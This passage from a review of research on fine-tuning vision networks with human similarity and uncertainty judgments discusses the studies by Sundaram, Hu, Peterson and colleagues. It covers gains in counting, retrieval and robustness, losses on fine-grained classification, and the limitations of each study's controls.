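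- Instance retrieval: Given a customer's photograph of a garment, the network had to find the same garment among 21,438 other pictures. All six networks improved. CLIP ranked a correct picture first 8.6% of the time, up from 4.6%, and the DreamSim combination 23.4%, up from 13.5%.

The tests on semantic segmentation (labelling each part of a picture) and depth estimation used only DINO and DINOv2, and also applied the loss to the representations of image patches. Depth estimation improved in 27 of 36 comparisons and segmentation in 16 of 20. DINO improved in every segmentation comparison. DINOv2 did worse in four, all on datasets that had been part of its original training data, and fine-tuning may have undone some of what it had learned about them.

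OpenFlamingo, a model that processes images and text, also classified new pictures more accurately when an aligned network picked the three labelled examples in its prompt. *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025) reports that alignment helps in working out from brain activity what a person is looking at.

Only one of these tests has a clear distribution shift between training and test images. Sundaram and colleagues fitted a depth readout on the NYUv2 dataset and tested it on the 4D Light Field dataset. DINO improved on all six measures, while DINOv2 improved on three and got worse on three. The retrieval task has something like a shift too, because the two photographs of a garment can differ in lighting, background and pose. The paper's abstract refers to "out-of-distribution domains" such as medical images, but the readout for those was trained and tested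 on the same kind of image. The study didn't include BREEDS, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C or ImageNet-R, so it provides little evidence about OOD robustness in recognition.

### Where accuracy fell

Sundaram and colleagues also fitted linear classifiers to the frozen networks on a collection of 19 datasets. These are the average changes across the six networks for some of them, calculated from their results:

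| Task | Average change in points | Networks that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes (SUN397) | −4.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Pet breeds | −3.7 | 0 of 6 |
| Textures (DTD) | −3.2 | 0 of 6 |
| 100 kinds of object (CIFAR-100) | −2.8 | 0 of 6 |
| Flowers | −2.7 | 0 of 6 |
| Digits in street photographs (SVHN) | +3.8 | 5 of 6 |
| Viewing angle around an object (sNORB) | +7.6 | 6 of 6 |
| Orientation of a shape (dSprites) | +7.9 | 6 of 6 |
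| Position of a shape (dSprites) | +18.1 | 6 of 6 |

On the seven natural-image datasets, 35 of 42 results got worse. Most changes on the medical and satellite images were small, which better fits the abstract's description of performance on other tasks as "widely preserved". gLocal had slightly improved CLIP's accuracy on SUN397, although it is a much gentler method and the test used only five labelled pictures per class.

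On Clevr-Count, all six networks improved when the count came from nearest neighbours, but five of the six got worse when it came from a linear classifier. Sundaram and colleagues point out that classification accuracy treats a count that is off by one the same as any other wrong count. The readout may also matter, because a trained classifier relies less than nearest neighbours do on distances between the network's representations. Some of the gain in counting may therefore come from giving more weight to features the network already had. That can't explain all the results, since a linear readout also got much better at finding a shape's position.

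### Comparing the datasets directly

The gains from NIGHTS could come from further training of any kind. To check, Sundaram and colleagues fine-tuned networks with the same settings on 13,900 triplets from each of four sources: NIGHTS, BAPPS, THINGS and ImageNet. The ImageNet triplets required no human similarity judgments, since each combined two pictures from one class with one from another.

Fine-tuning on NIGHTS gave the largest gains in counting, retrieval, segmentation and depth estimation. In counting and retrieval, BAPPS and the ImageNet triplets made little difference, and THINGS made the networks worse overall. On a selection of the classification datasets, the original network usually beat all four fine-tuned versions, and BAPPS and ImageNet often lowered performance less than NIGHTS did. During training on NIGHTS, retrieval improved quickly at first but declined after about 1,000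 steps, though it stayed above its original level.

The ImageNet triplets show that further training with this loss isn't enough to produce the gains. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of likeness people judged, because the networks trained on THINGS also learned from much noisier labels. NIGHTS has unanimous answers, while a THINGS triplet usually has one person's answer, and about a third of those answers differ from the most popular one. As with the earlier attempts to fine-tune directly on THINGS, the harm may come from how the researchers used the judgments as well as from what people judged.

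The images differ too, and networks might benefit from seeing the synthetic images in NIGHTS regardless of the labels. Partly for this reason, Sundaram and colleagues included SynCLR, which had already learned from generated images, and it also improved. A more direct control would keep the NIGHTS images and replace the human answers with a network's.

### Starting with human judgments

In *Beginning with You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reversed the usual order. They first trained the image half of a CLIP network on NIGHTS, starting from random weights, and then trained the whole network on 15 million captioned images. The first stage took about 3 GPU-hours and the second about 3,800. The control was trained the same way but without the first stage.

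They tested both networks without any labelled examples, by having them match each picture to the name of a class. The network that started with NIGHTS did better on 23 of 29 datasets, worse on five and equally well on one. These are its results on ImageNet and five shifted test sets:

| Test set | Random start | NIGHTS start | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 15.1% | 18.9% | 3.8 |
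| ImageNet-V2 | 8.3% | 13.1% | 4.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 10.3% | 15.0% | 4.7 |
| ObjectNet | 5.5% | 7.3% | 1.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 4.0% | 5.3% | 1.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 3.0% | 4.1% | 1.1 |

Accuracy on shifted images clearly rose, but it is hard to tell whether it rose more than ImageNet accuracy would predict. The average gain on the five shifted sets was 2.7 points, less than the gain on ImageNet. In relative terms, though, accuracy rose by 33% to 58% on the shifted sets and by 25% on ImageNet. Absolute and relative gains can easily differ in this way when accuracies are so low, and Hu and colleagues didn't calculate effective robustness.

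The 23 wins are also weaker evidence than they seem. Hu and colleagues note that a lucky or unlucky choice of random starting weights can shift ImageNet accuracy by several points, about the size of their gain, but they report no repeated runs. They also did not train a control network on the NIGHTS pictures with shuffled answers, so the benefit might come from early training on any triplets rather than from the human judgments. Both networks are weak compared with LiT, an earlier method they cite, which reached 85.2% on ImageNet without labelled examples. A head start may matter much less for a network that good.

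If the gains are real, the timing of the training on human judgments matters a great deal. Accuracy rose by 3 to 8 points on flowers, pet breeds, textures and CIFAR-100, four of the datasets on which every network in the study by Sundaram and colleagues got worse. Training on captions afterwards could restore fine distinctions that NIGHTS doesn't require. The two studies also used different readouts and very different networks, so timing may not be the only cause of the difference.

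Hu and colleagues tested the usual order on their own control network, and its accuracy at finding a matching caption for a picture on the first try fell from 14.2% to 1.3%, almost the level of guessing. But they changed only the image half of the network. If pictures move in the shared space and captions don't, the two no longer match, even if the picture representations are still good. This result is a reason for caution with networks that match images with text, but it doesn't show that training on human judgments afterwards ruins the picture representations.

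### Learning from people's doubts about labels

An older line of work uses people's uncertainty about a single picture instead of their judgments of similarity. *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019) introduced CIFAR-10H, a dataset of 511,400 answers from 2,571 people for the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, or about 51 per picture. The pictures are only 32 pixels wide and belong to ten classes, such as cat, dog and truck.

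Ordinary training treats a cat picture as 100% cat. Peterson and colleagues used the spread of people's answers as the target, with the loss

$$-\sum_c p_{\text{people}}(c \mid x)\,\log p_{\text{network}}(c \mid x).$$

If 80% of people say "cat" and 20% say "dog", the loss is lowest when the network gives those probabilities. The 20% for "dog" also carries some information about similarity, since people rarely mistake a cat for a truck.

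Training eight convolutional networks on these targets instead of ordinary labels raised their average accuracy on other CIFAR-10 pictures from 83.5% to 84.5%. On ImageNet-Far, where a gazelle counts as a deer and a zebra as a horse, it rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. This set loosely resembles BREEDS, and the networks had not trained on its pictures. The gain is small, but all eight networks improved on every test set.

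The networks' confidence changed much more. Cross-entropy, here the average of $-\log p$ for the right class, fell from 2.9 to 1.8 on ImageNet-Far. A network that gave all ten classes the same probability would score 2.3. The ordinary networks did worse than this even though they were right half the time, so they must often have given a wrong class a probability close to 1.

Peterson and colleagues also checked whether the networks needed people's answers about each picture. They fine-tuned networks that had already learned CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of similar pictures. Averaging their results for the eight networks gives:

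| Labels used for fine-tuning | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 0.45 |
| Mixup (blends of two pictures and their labels) | 0.41 |
| People's answers averaged over each class | 0.40 |
| People's answers for each picture | 0.39 |
| One human answer drawn at random each time | 0.37 |

The class averages provide most of the improvement, although they contain only ten sets of probabilities. Knowing that people generally confuse cats with dogs is nearly as useful here as knowing which cat pictures they are unsure about. Using the answers for each picture was clearly better only for predicting people's uncertainty about other pictures, with a cross-entropy of 0.31 against 0.39 for the class averages.

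Peterson and colleagues also report more resistance to adversarial attacks, but the evidence for this is weak. Under a one-step attack, human labels raised average accuracy from about 21% to 25%, with five networks improving, two getting worse and one unchanged. Under a stronger attack that repeats the step many times, accuracy fell to 0% with ordinary labels and 1% with human ones. Cross-entropy under the one-step attack was about half as high with human labels, but a less confident network gets a lower cross-entropy when it is wrong, even if it is just as easy to fool.

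These networks are small and old by current standards, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to newer ones. AligNet's teacher still uses the idea of learning from probabilities instead of single choices. But Muttenthaler and colleagues didn't use shifted images when they compared this approach with gLocal, so the comparison doesn't show whether human uncertainty adds robustness.

### Different judgments are partly independent

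Training a network on one kind of human judgment may barely improve its agreement with another, which suggests that these judgments don't all measure one general "humanlikeness". Muttenthaler and colleagues scored five of AligNet's student networks on BAPPS, where people compare damaged image patches. The networks' agreement with people had risen by 11 to 26 points on THINGS, but on BAPPS it rose by an average of only 0.2 points across six types of patch. Of the 30 individual BAPPS scores, 20 rose, seven fell and three stayed the same.

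Even the direction of the change varied by network and task. DINOv1 got significantly worse on patches with artificial distortions but significantly better on the output of image-processing programs, such as those that add colour. DINOv2 didn't change significantly on either. The other three networks mostly improved slightly.

So a network can learn a lot about which things people group together without learning much about how visible they find a blur. The test exaggerates how independent these two kinds of judgment are, though, because it used the first five layers, and AligNet changes the later layers most. The trade-off that Hernández-Cámara and colleagues found between accuracy and agreement about distortions also suggests some independence.

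### Which differences should a network ignore?

A similarity judgment tells a network which differences matter and which it can ignore. Whether that helps depends on whether the task needs the ignored differences. Suppose a network has two features, one for the kind of animal and one for the number of animals. Judgments of kind double the first and halve the second, and judgments of appearance do the opposite. (The numbers are invented.)

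| Picture | Original | After judgments of kind | After judgments of appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dog | (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 2) |
| Three dogs | (0, 3) | (0, 1.5) | (0, 6) |
| One cat | (2, 1) | (4, 0.5) | (1, 2) |

In the original network, the single dog is equally far from the three dogs and the cat. After training on judgments of kind, it is 1 away from the three dogs and 4 away from the cat, so its nearest neighbour has the right name but the wrong count. After training on judgments of appearance, the distances swap and the nearest neighbour has the right count but the wrong name, so neither version is better in general.

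What varies in the NIGHTS triplets explains much of the pattern in the results. The images often differ in the number, position or pose of objects, and networks trained on them improved at counting and at finding positions and viewing angles. The triplets seldom require telling one breed or flower from another, and the networks became less accurate at this. Sundaram and colleagues give a similar explanation for the drop, that images that look alike may belong to different fine-grained categories.

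With enough labels, a linear readout could undo the reweighting in this example, but not if training had shrunk a feature to zero or merged it with others. Accuracy on breeds and flowers dropped even with trained readouts, which suggests that fine-tuning on NIGHTS made some of the detail harder to recover. The penalties in gLocal and AligNet reduce this risk.

The same reasoning applies to robustness, because each distribution shift requires a network to ignore something different. On BREEDS, it has to ignore differences between breeds, and training on judgments of kind encourages this. On ImageNet-C, it has to ignore noise and blur. Training on BAPPS might even be harmful there, since people judging damaged patches treat the damage as a difference that matters. On ImageNet-R, the network has to ignore artistic style, which people may have treated as important in their NIGHTS judgments, so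 training on NIGHTS might also be harmful. But the network that Hu and colleagues trained first on NIGHTS and then on captions gained 4.7 points on ImageNet-R, so either this prediction is wrong or the caption training outweighed the effect.
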